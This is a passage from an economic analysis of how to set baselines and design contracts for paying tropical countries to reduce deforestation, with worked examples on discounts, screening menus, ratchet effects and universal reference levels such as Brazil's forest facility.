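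In van Benthem and Kerr's main example, converted to dollars, clearing a plot does $1,000 of damage to the climate and the buyer pays $1,000 to prevent it. Clearing the average plot would lose its owner $2,000, with a standard deviation of $2,000, so about 16 owners in 100 would clear without a scheme. The buyer's estimates have a standard error of $1,000. The first row of the table comes from their simulation, and the other two come from applying their formulas to the same forest.

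| Policy | Plots really saved, per 100 | Spurious plots, per 100 | Spurious share | Cost per plot really saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full price, baseline right on average | 5.3 | 4.4 | 45% | $1,830 |
| Half price, same baseline | 2.7 | 4.4 | 62% | $1,330 |
| Full price, payment only if estimated profit is above $1,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 31% | $1,450 |

The lower price and the stricter baseline save the same amount of forest here, but the lower price leaves almost four times as many spurious plots. It still costs slightly less per plot saved, because each spurious plot costs half as much. A donor that only wants to save forest on a small budget might reasonably prefer it. Van Benthem and Kerr accept this as the only good reason for discounting. In their 2010 paper, they found that the deals acceptable to both buyers and sellers typically combine a discount with a strict baseline, since buyers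 dislike paying for nothing.

The model's most hopeful result comes when one seller controls 100 plots and has to enrol all or none of them. The buyer's errors then mostly cancel out, and the spurious share drops from 45% to 2%. But this assumes that the errors on different plots are independent. When van Benthem and Kerr made neighbouring plots' errors and profits almost perfectly correlated, the share was 38%. National reference levels are probably closer to this second case, because one beef boom can affect every forest in a country.

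The model also assumes that owners can decide whether to join but can't influence the buyer's estimate, whereas a government often supplies that estimate itself. A lower price reduces what a government gains by inflating its reference level, but it reduces the gain from protecting forest just as much, so inflating remains as attractive as before compared with conserving.

### Three countries

The same thing happens with whole countries. Without payment, country A would emit 80 units, B would emit 100 and C would emit 120. The buyer can't tell them apart, so it assigns each a baseline of 100, which is right on average. Each country can cut its emissions by up to 15 units for $6 a unit, and the buyer pays $10 a credit.

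A cuts 15 units, emits 65 and sells 35 credits. B cuts 15 units, emits 85 and sells 15 credits. C would still emit 105 after cutting as much as it can, so it has nothing to sell and stays out. The buyer gets 50 credits for 30 units of real reduction.

If the price falls to $7, A and B still make money on every unit they cut, so the buyer again gets 50 credits for 30 units of actual cuts, at a lower cost. If it falls to $5, cutting no longer pays. B then has nothing to sell, but A still receives 20 credits for emitting 80, which it would have emitted anyway, so the buyer spends all its money on reductions that never happened.

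With a baseline of 95 and the full price, A sells 30 credits and B sells 10. B makes only $10 after paying for its cuts, but that is enough to keep it in the program. The buyer gets 40 credits for 30 units of cuts.

The buyer could also keep the baseline at 100 and issue 0.7 credits for each unit below it, at $10 a credit. For the sellers this equals a price of $7 a unit, so they make the same cuts and receive the same $350. But the buyer issues only 35 credits, instead of 50, for the 30 units.

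| Policy | Countries that join | Credits | Real reduction | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 100, $10 a credit | A, B | 50 | 30 | $500 |
| Baseline 100, $7 a credit | A, B | 50 | 30 | $350 |
| Baseline 100, $5 a credit | A | 20 | 0 | $100 |
| Baseline 100, 0.7 credits a unit, $10 a credit | A, B | 35 | 30 | $350 |
| Baseline 95, $10 a credit | A, B | 40 | 30 | $400 |
| Baseline 90, $10 a credit | A | 25 | 15 | $250 |

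The form of the discount matters when buyers use credits to offset emissions, but not when a donor retires them. Such a donor should care only about money and forest, so $7 a credit is as good to it as 0.7 credits a unit. But if airlines buy all the credits to cover their own emissions, total emissions rise by 20 units at $7 a credit and by only 5 at 0.7 credits a unit. Van Benthem and Kerr make the same distinction. A lower price with one-for-one exchange gives the gain to the companies that buy the credits, while requiring them to hand in more than one credit for each tonne they emit can give some of the gain to the climate.

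Issuing fewer credits makes each credit stand for more units, so the real units come closer to covering the claims, but the spurious share of those units is still 40% at both $10 and $7. It also fails if conservation costs more than the effective price. If cutting a unit cost $8 instead of $6, an effective price of $7 would stop A and B from cutting anything, and A would still sell 14 credits.

### The cost of being strict

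A buyer can lower the baseline too far, as the last row of the table shows. At a baseline of 90, B could sell only 5 credits for $50 after spending $90, so it drops out. A stays because it still has 10 unearned credits. Real reductions fall by half, and the spurious share of credits rises back to 40%. To eliminate spurious credits, the buyer would have to lower the baseline to 80, where A sells 15 credits for 15 real units and nobody else takes part.

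C is outside the scheme under all of these policies, although it can cut as many units as the others at the same cost. To bring C in, the buyer would have to raise the common baseline to at least 114. The buyer would then get 45 units of real reduction, 50% more, but would pay for 87 credits. Countries with rising deforestation are in C's position, and they are often where new roads and farms threaten the most forest.

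Stricter rules can thus protect a buyer's money or help ensure that a credit represents a real emissions reduction, while reducing how much forest the scheme saves. In van Benthem and Kerr's model, stricter baselines likewise reduce both the forest saved and the total gain to society. These are predictions, though, and nobody has a good record of which countries stayed out because a standard was too strict rather than because they lacked a buyer or a map.

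ART makes an exception for places with a lot of forest and little clearing, which have a separate crediting level under TREES. In May 2026 ICVCM decided that credits under this level could carry its label only if ART tightened the rules. Governments have to describe what they are doing about the main causes of clearing and, when they renew the level, give evidence of a significant threat of higher emissions. The conditions are sensible, but the evidence of a threat will again be a forecast from the government that wants the credits.

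Such a forecast would raise payments to Guyana much more under a discount than under a strict baseline. If Guyana's emissions stayed at their measured average, the adjustment alone would earn it $108 million a year at $5 a tonne. Norway's 35% discount would only reduce that to about $70 million, while a donor that started paying at the measured average would owe nothing until emissions fell. But if high gold prices brought in thousands of new miners, Guyana could work hard to keep them out of most of its forest and still earn nothing from that donor because its emissions had risen.

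A buyer should apply any deduction to a figure that the seller can't change. A government that expects a 10% deduction can ask for a reference level of 44.4 million tonnes instead of 40 million and still end up with about 40 million. A measured average over years fixed by the standard is much harder to inflate, so a 10% deduction from it is more likely to have its full effect.

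## Can a contract make a country reveal its true counterfactual?

Discounts and stricter baselines start from the buyer's guess at what a country would have emitted. Economists who study contracts have looked for a way to get the answer from the country itself. The buyer offers a choice of deals, designed so that a country under heavy pressure to clear forest prefers one and a country under little pressure prefers another. The buyer can then tell which kind of country it is dealing with from the deal the country signs. Insurers use this method, called screening, when they sell a cheap policy with a large excess, which appeals mostly to people who don't expect to claim.

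The deals have to meet two conditions:

- The participation constraint: each country must do at least as well with its deal as by refusing.
- The incentive constraint: each country must do at least as well with the deal meant for it as with the deal meant for the other.

To meet the second condition, the buyer usually has to pay one of the countries more than its costs. The excess is an information rent, which the country earns only because the buyer can't see its counterfactual.

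### A worked example

Suppose a country would emit either 80 or 100 units without payment, with equal odds. The country knows which, but the buyer doesn't. Cutting *a* units costs the country *a*²/2, and each unit cut is worth 10 to the buyer.

If the buyer knew the counterfactual, it would ask for a cut of 10 units, because any further unit would cost more than it is worth. The cut costs the country 50 and is worth 100 to the buyer, so the buyer pays 50 and gains 50. A low emitter would cut its emissions to 70 and a high emitter to 90.

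Suppose the buyer doesn't know which emitter it faces and offers both contracts, "emit 70 for 50" and "emit 90 for 50". Both emitters take the second, and the low emitter, which would have emitted 80 anyway, collects 50 without cutting its emissions. The buyer gains 50 in one case and loses 50 in the other, so its expected gain is zero.

It can do better by working out the two contracts together:

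1. The buyer asks the high emitter for a cut of *h* and pays exactly what that costs, *h*²/2. If it paid less, the high emitter would refuse.
2. The low emitter could sign this contract too. It would have to keep its emissions to 100 − *h*, and as long as *h* is below 20 it can do so without cutting anything. It would make a profit of *h*²/2.
3. The buyer therefore has to let the low emitter make the same profit on its own contract. For a cut of *l*, it pays *l*²/2 + *h*²/2, and the second term is the information rent.
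4. The buyer's expected gain is ½ × (10*l* − *l*²/2 − *h*²/2) + ½ × (10*h* − *h*²/2).
5. The best *l* is 10, as before, because the rent doesn't depend on it. The terms with *h* add up to 5*h* − *h*²/2, which is largest when *h* is 5.

The best menu is therefore "emit 95 for 12.5" and "emit 70 for 62.5". The high emitter picks the first, since getting down to 70 would cost it 450. The low emitter gains 12.5 from either contract, so raising the second payment by a penny would make it choose the second.

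| What the buyer offers | Low emitter | High emitter | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right contract for each, with full information | Cuts 10 for 50 | Cuts 10 for 50 | 50 |
| The same two contracts, open to both | Cuts nothing for 50 | Cuts 10 for 50 | 0 |
| Only "emit 70 for 50" | Cuts 10 for 50 | Refuses | 25 |
| "Emit 70 for 62.5" or "emit 95 for 12.5" | Cuts 10 for 62.5 | Cuts 5 for 12.5 | 37.5 |

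With one baseline and one price per unit, the buyer could earn at most 25 here, and only by setting the baseline so low that the high emitter stayed out.

The low emitter earns the rent because it can pass for a high emitter at no cost, while the high emitter can't do the reverse. This is uncomfortable, since the country whose forest was in less danger makes a profit and the country whose forest was in more danger only breaks even. But without the rent, the low emitter would choose the contract meant for the high emitter and cut nothing.

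The buyer asks the high emitter for a smaller cut than would be efficient, to keep the low emitter's rent down. At a cut of 10, the high emitter's last unit costs about as much as it is worth. Giving it up loses the buyer almost nothing and lowers the low emitter's rent by nearly 10. The buyer keeps reducing the cut until, at 5, the loss from giving up another unit equals the saving in rent. As a result, some worthwhile reductions aren't made. The sixth unit, for example, would cost the high emitter 5.5 and be worth 10, but the buyer doesn't ask for it.

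This waste grows if most countries are low emitters. The best *h* is 10 times the probability that the country is a high emitter, so if nine in ten countries were low emitters, the buyer would ask a high emitter to cut only one unit.

The buyer can also work out how much of the reduction is additional from the contract the country chooses, since a country that signs "emit 70" must have been on course to emit 80. Mason (2018), in *Optimal Contracts for Discouraging Deforestation with Risk Averse Agents*, points out that a regulator needs this information to account properly for carbon credits.

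### What a menu might save

The best estimates of the savings are for landowners in the United States. In *Contracting for Impure Public Goods*, Mason and Plantinga (2011) designed a menu of contracts for a government that wants more forest. Each contract combines a price per acre with a lump sum the owner gives back, known as a clawback, and contracts with a bigger clawback offer a higher price. In their simulation, adding 50 million acres of forest this way cost the government about $4 billion a year less than a uniform subsidy, which also pays owners for forest they would have kept anyway.

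Plantinga, in *How well can we predict land use?*, gives figures for three regions, in millions of dollars.

| Region | Extra forest (acres) | Government pays, menu | Government pays, subsidy | Cost to landowners, menu | Cost to landowners, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 181,000 | 12.0 | 59.5 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Minnesota | 1,262,000 | 84.5 | 163.0 | 31.6 | 19.8 |
| Western Oregon and Washington | 7,000 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

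Across the three regions, the menu lowers the government's bill by 58%, from $230.5 million to $96.9 million. But the same forest costs landowners $36.0 million to provide instead of $21.4 million, because the extra acres don't always come from the owners who can supply them at the lowest cost. Most of the saving is money that landowners no longer receive. A donor with a fixed budget would still value that saving because it could buy more forest elsewhere.

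Kerr (2012) warns in *The Economics of International Policy Agreements to Reduce Emissions from Deforestation* that the result may not generalise. In the American data, the owners who would have kept the most forest anyway could also add more at very low cost. A high price was therefore worth a lot to them, and they would accept a large clawback to get it. Nobody has shown that the same is true of countries.

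### Paying for forest or for policies

*Designing REDD+ Contracts to Resolve Additionality Issues* (Chiroleu-Assouline, Poudou and Roussel, 2018) applies the theory to countries. It proposes dropping the reference level and paying according to how much forest a country clears, which satellites can measure. As an alternative, it proposes paying for policies that prevent clearing, and it shows that this reverses the incentive to lie.

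In their example, two countries have 1,000 square kilometres of forest each. Without payment, the first would clear 150 square kilometres and the second 200. A donor with full information would pay the first country 6,400 to clear only 110, and the second 9,600 to clear only 120. But if the first country poses as the second, it receives 9,600 for clearing only 120, which costs it 4,350, leaving it a profit of 5,250.

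If the donor pays for policies instead, it pays the first country 6,400 to avoid clearing 40 square kilometres and the second 9,600 to avoid clearing 80. The second country then gains by posing as the first. It receives 6,400 for avoiding 40 square kilometres of clearing but spends only 2,400, keeping 4,000, because giving up farmland costs a country less when it still clears 160 square kilometres than when it clears 110.

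Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues therefore propose offering both kinds of contract. Countries under little threat would choose payment for measured clearing, and countries under heavy threat would choose payment for policies. With possible counterfactuals spread evenly between 150 and 200, the average rent is 2,333 with clearing contracts alone, 2,000 with policy contracts alone, and 1,480 with both. Rents shrink because a country profits by posing as one further along the range, and each contract now covers only about half of that range. Offering both leads to only slightly less clearing, an average of 118.7 square kilometres compared with 120 under clearing contracts alone.

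The policy contracts assume that the donor can tell how much forest a policy saves, which is doubtful. If it could, it could get the counterfactual by adding that area to the clearing on the satellite map, and it wouldn't need a menu. In practice, a donor can check that a government has created a park or hired 500 rangers, but not how many hectares they saved.

Past attempts to buy policies are also discouraging. Kerr cites an internal International Monetary Fund review that found that tightly budgeted aid with conditions never brought about reforms. In the late 1980s, Indonesia's timber industry persuaded the government to reject the terms of World Bank loans meant to reduce deforestation. Paying for policies may still suit a government that wants reform and needs help against domestic opponents, but then the donor has to judge how sincere the government is.

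### Hurdles as a screen

A scheme can also screen people by being harder to join. Jack and Jayachandran (2019), in *Self-selection into payments for ecosystem services programs*, show that paperwork and other hurdles to enrolment can improve a scheme if they mostly deter people who would have kept their forest anyway.

In their example, all ten landholders would join a scheme with no hurdles to entry, although five would have conserved without it. If hurdles are added that are highest for those five, nine landholders join, including everyone who would have cleared, and the benefit per dollar rises by about a tenth. But the total gain falls from 40 to 15, because joining now takes time and effort. If the hurdles are highest for the landholders who would have cleared, only the other five join and the scheme prevents no clearing.

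Some of the evidence comes from a randomised trial in Uganda, where a charity offered forest owners in 60 villages $28 a hectare to stop clearing. Villages with the offer lost 4.2% of their tree cover and the others lost 9.1%, so the payments didn't go only to owners who weren't going to clear. That could have happened, because about a third of the owners with the offer signed up, and about a third of owners in the other villages had no net loss of trees. Judging by their characteristics, the owners who joined would otherwise have cleared about as much as the average owner.

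Some owners stayed out because they found the contract complicated or feared that it was a trick to take their land. Owners who had signed a contract before were 10 percentage points more likely to join, and they also tended to clear more. The unfamiliar paperwork therefore seems to have kept out some people who would have conserved anyway. The correlation was weak, though, and this screening effect was unintended. In a tree-planting trial in Malawi, Jack and Jayachandran found no clear relation between the traits that made people keen to join and those associated with keeping trees alive.

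Entry hurdles probably screen out the wrong countries. Preparing to join REDD+ is hardest for weak governments, which may also be the least able to stop forest clearing.

Restricting a seller's choices can work better than adding to them. *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra, 2024) reports a trial in Mexico that compared the usual contract, in which landowners choose which parcels to enrol, with one that made them enrol all their forest. The stricter contract reduced deforestation by 41% compared with the usual one. Owners could no longer enrol only the parcels they meant to keep and clear the rest. Fewer owners complied with the stricter contract (71% against 94%), but it was still 4.6 times as cost-effective (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Redesigning Payments for Ecosystem Services in Mexico to Increase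 Cost-Effectiveness*). Similarly, counting clearing nationwide would stop a government from enrolling only the provinces least at risk of clearing, though it wouldn't reveal the country's counterfactual.

### Promises that no court enforces

No court can make a donor government pay or stop a forest country from clearing its forest. Cordero Salas, Roe and Sohngen (2012), in *Addressing Additionality in REDD Contracts when Formal Enforcement is Absent*, work out which contracts both sides would keep if their only reason to do so were the prospect of future deals.

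In their model, the landholder who would have kept more forest anyway earns the rent, as in the worked example. The buyer pays nothing until the end of each period, because a seller paid in advance could keep the money and clear the forest. In their view, sellers can afford to wait, since leaving a forest alone mostly means forgoing income rather than spending cash. That is less true of a country whose ministry has to pay rangers every month. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues suggest that the donor could lend such a country money and cancel the debt once it has delivered.

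Late payment protects the buyer but leaves the seller exposed. In the worked example, a buyer could refuse to pay the low emitter once the year was over. It would save 62.5, but the country would stop cooperating and the buyer would lose a gain of 37.5 in every later year. If it values next year's gain at a fraction *δ* of this year's, it will pay only if

37.5 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 62.5

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.625. With full information it would pay 50 and gain 50 a year, and a *δ* of 0.5 would be enough. Hidden information therefore makes the promise harder to believe as well as more expensive. If elections gave the scheme a 40% chance of ending each year, *δ* could not exceed 0.6, and the low emitter would be foolish to sign.

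Kerr describes how these fears affect the length of contracts. The country worries that the buyer will stop paying after it has made changes that are hard to undo, such as rerouting a road or creating a park, so it wants a firm long-term commitment. The buyer worries that the country will take the money and clear the forest later, so it prefers to pay for protection year by year. But a country that expects only a few years of payments has little reason to reroute the road.

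Risk raises the price a buyer must pay. If a jump in crop prices could wipe out a country's payments, the country will ask for a more generous baseline before it joins. Kerr argues that when countries are more risk-averse than buyers, it may be efficient for the buyer to bear risks the country can't control, such as commodity prices and large fires. Mason makes the related point that landowners may accept less money from a buyer that offers a steady income instead of an uncertain one.

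### Would it work between countries?

How well a menu works depends on how well the buyer knows the possible counterfactuals. If the country in the example would have emitted 90 anyway, it would sign "emit 95 for 12.5" and do nothing. If it would have emitted 70, it would collect 62.5 without cutting emissions. If it would have emitted 110, it would refuse both contracts, because cutting to 95 would cost it 112.5. A longer menu can cover more cases, but to set the payments the buyer still has to know roughly how likely each case is.

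For American landowners, researchers can estimate this from data on many similar plots. Plantinga estimates that owners of the best farmland in Alabama would keep between 1% and 48.5% of it as forest. No such data exist for countries, because there are too few of them and Brazil's experience is a poor guide to Gabon's. Auctions can also make sellers honest through competition, but Kerr thinks they suit policy within a country better than deals between countries.

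Getting a low emitter to be honest is more expensive if it and the buyer expect to sign a second contract a year later. A low emitter that chooses "emit 70" reveals its type, so the buyer will offer it only 50 the next time, leaving it no rent. If it had posed as a high emitter, it would have earned 12.5 without cutting its emissions. The buyer, convinced that it was a high emitter, would then have offered "emit 90 for 50", which it could also have accepted without making any cuts. Lying therefore earns it 62.5 over the two years. For honesty to earn as much, the buyer would have to offer 112.5 in the first year for a cut worth 100. The buyer could instead promise to repeat the original menu, but it would then have to pay 62.5 in the second year for a cut it knew it could get for 50.

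Renegotiation undermines the other contract. Once a high emitter has signed "emit 95", both sides know that it could cut five more units for 37.5, and that these cuts would be worth 50 to the buyer. Both would gain by replacing the contract with a bigger one. But a low emitter that expected this would also sign "emit 95" and wait for the better offer. Cordero Salas and colleagues set renegotiation aside because a landholder who breaks the contract has destroyed the forest and has nothing left to sell. That reason is less convincing for a country, which can exceed its limit this year and still have nearly all its forest. It also doesn't apply when both sides have kept the contract and want a better one.

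The politics may be harder still. Every country would see the same menu, but the low emitter would end up with 6.25 for each unit it cut and the high emitter with 2.5. The high emitter's minister would have to explain at home why a neighbour whose forest was safer got a better rate. By signing, the neighbour's minister would in effect admit that the country had never meant to clear much. Kerr doubts that a buyer could offer countries different contracts, or offer a menu only once.

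Donors also keep secret how much they are willing to pay. If a country with costs of 50 holds out for 90, and a donor that would pay 100 pretends its limit is 60, they may fail to agree on a deal that would have benefited both.

Sometimes the buyer already has the information it needs. Chiroleu-Assouline and colleagues cite Norway's first agreement with Guyana, worth $250 million, which used a deforestation rate of 0.275% a year although the actual rate from 2000 to 2009 was about 0.03%. They suspect that Guyana earned a rent from what it alone knew about its plans, but add that Norway urgently needed to get its programme started. The second explanation seems stronger, because Norway could have looked up the past rate. A menu of contracts wouldn't help a buyer that knowingly accepts a generous baseline.

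A single long contract would avoid some of these problems. If the buyer fixed the terms for ten years, a low emitter could be honest without losing its rent the following year, and the buyer's law could make the terms hard to reopen. But a country can only reveal what it knows when it signs, and by the eighth year, changes in the price of beef or gold may have made its counterfactual very different.

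## Could the baseline be set after the fact, or by one formula for all?

A buyer can set the baseline itself, instead of taking it from the seller, in two ways. It can wait until the crediting period is over and use the amount of forest people cleared in similar places that had no payment programme, so it doesn't have to forecast causes of deforestation such as the price of beef. Or it can publish one formula before anyone joins and apply it to every country.

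### A baseline from other places

Evaluators use synthetic control and matching to find out what a programme achieved, but a certifier could also use them to decide how many credits to issue. Suppose a province has a programme, while two provinces in other countries, X and Y, have none. With synthetic control, the certifier would take four steps:

1. Before the programme starts, it names the places that may serve as comparisons and the past years it will use.
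2. It finds weights that make the comparison places reproduce the province's past clearing. In the table, 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y fit both past years exactly.
3. When the crediting year is over, it applies the same weights to what people actually cleared in X and Y.
4. It issues credits for the difference between that figure and the province's own clearing.

| Thousand hectares cleared | Province | X | Y | Weighted mix |
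|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before the start | 46 | 70 | 30 | 46 |
| One year before the start | 54 | 90 | 30 | 54 |
| Crediting year, if beef prices fall | 33 | 60 | 25 | 39 |
| Crediting year, if beef prices rise | 55 | 110 | 40 | 68 |

If beef prices fall, the province gets credit for 6,000 hectares, worth $12 million at $2,000 a hectare. With its past average of 50,000 hectares as the baseline, it would have got credit for 17,000, mostly because beef was cheap. If prices rise, it gets credit for 13,000 hectares, whereas it would have got none using the past average. The effect of beef prices cancels out as long as ranchers in X and Y respond to them as ranchers in the province do.

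Matching applies the same idea to small plots. If the matched plots outside a project lose 4% of their forest during the crediting period and the project's plots lose 3%, a 100,000-hectare project gets credit for saving 1,000 hectares.

Rau, Holland and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening the integrity of REDD+ credits*, tested matching on 27 placebo projects, areas of tropical forest that resembled real project sites but had no project. They treated each area as if a project had started there in 2011, and matched its plots with outside plots that had been similar up to that year. Since no project was protecting these areas, a perfect baseline would have equalled the actual clearing there over the next ten years.

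The matched plots explained 85% of the variation in clearing between the areas, while three forecasts made with data from before 2011 explained between 13% and 51%. The worst forecast carried forward each area's past clearing, as most countries do when they set a reference level. It explained up to 70% of the variation in the first year, so its poor result came from the length of the forecast.

Matching still had a typical error of 0.48 percentage points of forest a year, and its baselines were 0.30 points too high on average. In comparison, evaluators of real projects estimated an average saving of only 0.18% a year. The placebo areas may have been losing forest faster than those projects, which would make the errors larger, but a bias of that size could still produce many unearned credits. The forecasts were too low on average, so in that decade they would have cost the buyer less, at the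 sellers' expense. (Three of the researchers hold posts at a charity that develops the matching method.)

### What sellers can still do, and what they risk

If the baseline is set after the fact, a government can't calculate it before joining, so it can't time its entry to get the most generous one. Garcia and Sanford, who looked for gaming in jurisdictional programmes, recommend dynamic baselines. The baseline may still turn out too high by chance, but if it is equally likely to turn out too low, a country has no reason to expect overpayment when it decides whether to join.

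Clearing early still pays, though less than under a plain average. If the province had let ranchers clear 50,000 and 60,000 hectares in the two years before the start, instead of 46,000 and 54,000, weights of one half each would have fitted best. With falling beef prices, its baseline would then have been 42,500 hectares instead of 39,000, a gain of 3,500 hectares a year. Under a plain average, the gain would have been 5,000.

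Sellers face a new risk, because their income depends on what other governments do. If X sent in the army and reduced its clearing to 40,000 hectares, the province's baseline would drop to 31,000 and the province would earn nothing for the forest it had saved. It would find this out only after paying its rangers for the year.

Leakage causes an error in the opposite direction. Suppose half of the province's 6,000-hectare saving came from ranchers who moved to X and cleared forest there instead. The real saving is then 3,000 hectares. But clearing in X rises to 63,000 hectares, which raises the baseline to 40,200, so the province gets credit for 7,200.

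Fewer places are also left for comparison as more countries join. If X started its own programme, the certifier would have to drop it, and Y alone could never reproduce the province's history. If the certifier kept X in the mix, any success there would reduce the province's credits. Few large forests may soon remain outside these schemes, and Brazil already has no close match. A certifier can compare a province with others in its own country, but the comparison then misses the effects of national reforms they share, as may have happened in East Kalimantan.

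Rau and colleagues found that no official certification framework for REDD+ used baselines calculated afterwards. Verra has such a method for tree planting, where the comparison is easier because the land starts with few trees.

Technology is no longer much of an obstacle. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*, recalls that around 2019 colleagues took months to evaluate a single project, while satellite data and better software now make it possible to monitor every REDD+ project. The essay also gives a good reason to update baselines. Fire accounted for 42% of the world's tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its level twenty years earlier, and a baseline fitted to 2002 to 2012 could not have allowed for that increase.

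Projects are harder to finance if the baseline is set after the fact. They often wait about five years for income from credits, according to Rau and colleagues, and investors want to know how many credits to expect. A certifier could issue some credits on a forecast and correct the number later. Britain's Woodland Carbon Code already lets landowners choose between credits based on a forecast and more valuable ones issued after verification. Madhavapeddy expects the pressure to inflate baselines to disappear if credits fetch a much higher price. A higher price might help honest projects survive, but it would also increase the gain from credits that weren't earned.

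### Why good performance can be expensive

If a country's next level follows its recent emissions, it gains by holding back now. This is the ratchet effect.

Suppose a country would emit 40 million tonnes in each of two periods without payment. Its reference level for the first period is 40 million tonnes, and its level for the second is halfway between that and its actual emissions in the first. The buyer pays $5 a tonne. Cutting 5 million tonnes in a period costs the country $6.25 million and cutting 10 million costs $25 million, because each further tonne costs more than the last.

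| | Cuts 10 million tonnes in both periods | Cuts 5 million, then 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $50 million | $25 million |
| Second level | 35 million tonnes | 37.5 million tonnes |
| Second payment | $25 million | $37.5 million |
| Total cost of the cuts | $50 million | $31.25 million |
| Net gain | $25 million | $31.25 million |

The country earns more by doing half as much in the first period. The buyer gets 15 million tonnes instead of 20 million and pays more per tonne.

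In general, if the country expects to stay below its next level, cutting one more tonne in the first period is worth

*p* × (1 − *s* × *δ*)

where *p* is the price, *s* is the share of the cut that the buyer takes off the next level, and *δ* is what a dollar in the next period is worth today. If the next level follows emissions all the way down, *s* is 1. With five-year periods and interest at 10%, a price of $5 is then worth only $1.90 to the country.

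Donors make this worse because they save money by tightening a baseline once a country has done well. Edenhofer, Leisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Making international carbon markets work for Europe*, argue that governments expect this and underperform on purpose. Payments for beating a national climate target similarly reward a country for setting an easy one. A buyer can avoid tightening the baseline after good performance by never updating it, but then it goes out of date. Baselines calculated from other places reduce the problem only if the certifier keeps the original weights on those places. If it chooses new weights at renewal, a province that has cut its clearing will be matched with places where clearing was always low.

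### One level for every country

Banerjee and colleagues propose to end the ratchet with a reward fund that uses the same reference level for every country. Payments would depend on net deforestation, meaning emissions from clearing and degradation minus the carbon that restored forest takes up. The idea comes from Climate Policy Initiative's *The Reversing Deforestation Mechanism (RDM)*. Since a country's own record doesn't affect the level, cutting net deforestation now wouldn't reduce the country's later payments.

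The level is hard to choose. Suppose countries' emissions without payment are spread evenly from 80 units upwards, and the fund pays $10 for each unit below 90. At that price, each country that joins finds it worthwhile to cut 20 units, which costs it $100.

| Emissions without payment | Emissions with the fund | Units paid for | Units really cut | Payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 30 | 20 | $300 | $200 |
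| 90 | 70 | 20 | 20 | $200 | $100 |
| 100 | 80 | 10 | 20 | $100 | $0 |
| 110 | 110 | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The first country would receive $100 even if it changed nothing. The last would have to cut 20 units before it earned anything, so it stays out. Across the three countries that join, the units paid for but not cut equal the units cut but not paid for, so the fund pays for 60 units and gets 60. With an even spread like this one, no other combination of level and price would produce larger cuts for the same money. Half of the $600 is profit for the countries, which agrees with what Edenhofer, Leisinger and colleagues report for their own optimised funds.

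Banerjee and colleagues build a much fuller model, in which countries choose their net deforestation each year. They fit it to data from 76 tropical countries for 2002 to 2024. They find that this year's payment influences a country far more than the prospect of having more forest to earn from later, so a designer can treat each year almost separately. This lets them derive short formulas for the best reference level and price for any budget. The formulas assume an even spread of countries, but their results are within 10% of those from a model that includes each country individually.

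In their model, China and the European Union would each benefit from giving money, for a total of $9.6 billion a year. This would save 520,000 hectares of forest and avoid 213 million tonnes of emissions a year, at about $45 a tonne. Credits usually sell for $5 a tonne, but not all of them represent emissions that would otherwise have happened. If only one in nine does, they also cost $45 per tonne actually avoided. The single-site projects did slightly worse than that.

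The result depends on governments being able to choose how much forest people clear. A president who wants the money may still fail to stop illegal miners or ranchers. *How to scale up effective international climate finance by the EU?* (Edenhofer, Kalkuhl and Stern, 2025) offers some evidence that governments respond, citing research that found Norway's payments significantly reduced deforestation in Guyana. But Guyana had very little clearing to begin with, and the model also has to hold for Bolivia and the Congo.

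### The formula in practice

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025. Of the schemes in operation, it is the closest to one formula for all countries. It is meant to pay countries $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest. For each hectare cleared, the plan deducts the payment for 100 hectares, or for 200 if the country clears more than 0.3% of its forest a year (Harstad 2025, in *Improving Tropical Forest Financing*).

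A country with 10 million hectares of forest that clears 0.05% a year would receive $38 million without changing anything. A country with the same area of forest that clears 0.8% would receive nothing, because its deductions would exceed its whole payment. If the higher deduction applied to every hectare cleared, the second country would still receive nothing after cutting its clearing by a quarter. Harstad calls this lack of "bite" a severe flaw. Even in the first country, saving a hectare earns only about $400 in the first year, or $1 a tonne at 400 tonnes a hectare, because the facility spends most of its money on forest that is already safe.

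Harstad would replace the grants with loans that a country repays only if its deforestation exceeds a threshold. By taking such a loan, a government that might lose the next election could make it costly for its successor to clear the forest. Harstad estimates that this would save the same forest for 20% to 32% of the cost of grants. But the parties would have to agree on the threshold, and a country could bargain for a high one just as it now bargains for a high reference level.

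Another remedy is to let the level vary with things a government can't easily change. Edenhofer, Kalkuhl and Stern suggest predicting it from a country's income, population and geography. In their example, which covers oil used for transport, Uganda's predicted level is 5 million tonnes and it emits 4 million, so it would earn $50 million without doing anything. Ghana emits 10 million against a level of 9 million and would have to cut a million tonnes before it earned anything. Better predictions would shrink both errors but not remove them. An earlier fund design by Wheeler and co-authors also used a country's past clearing, which would probably make the predictions more accurate but could bring back the ratchet.

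### Gaming, budgets and cost

Under a universal formula, governments will try to game the negotiation over the formula. Each can work out beforehand how much it would be paid under each version, and those whose forests are under little threat will argue for a high reference level. But they have to win that argument in front of all the other countries and the donors, and they can't reopen it at each renewal.

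The formula also makes budgeting easier, because a finance minister can calculate from a satellite map how many tonnes will count. If the baseline came from other places, the minister would have to wait to see what happened there. The payment per tonne may still vary. A fund that divides $400 million among 80 million tonnes pays $5 a tonne, but it pays only $4 if low beef prices slow clearing and add another 20 million tonnes. The donor doesn't pay more in total when this happens, but a country that worked hard for its reduction also gets less per tonne.

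A more basic problem is that the facility's payments are hard to predict, because they depend on investment returns and on how much money it raises. Fern's *What is the Tropical Forests Forever Facility (TFFF)?* (2025) reports that 53 countries endorsed it but it raised only $6.7 billion of an expected $25 billion. The Jakarta Post's *How not to conserve tropical forests* (2026) gives the same $6.7 billion total in June 2026.

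Baselines calculated afterwards cost less per additional tonne if they are right on average. In the four-country example, they would bring in the country that emits 110, so the buyer could get the same 60 units by asking each country for 15 at $7.50 a unit, paying $450 instead of $600. If the baselines were 5 units too high on average, the buyer would pay $600 again, and risk-averse ministries would want extra payment.

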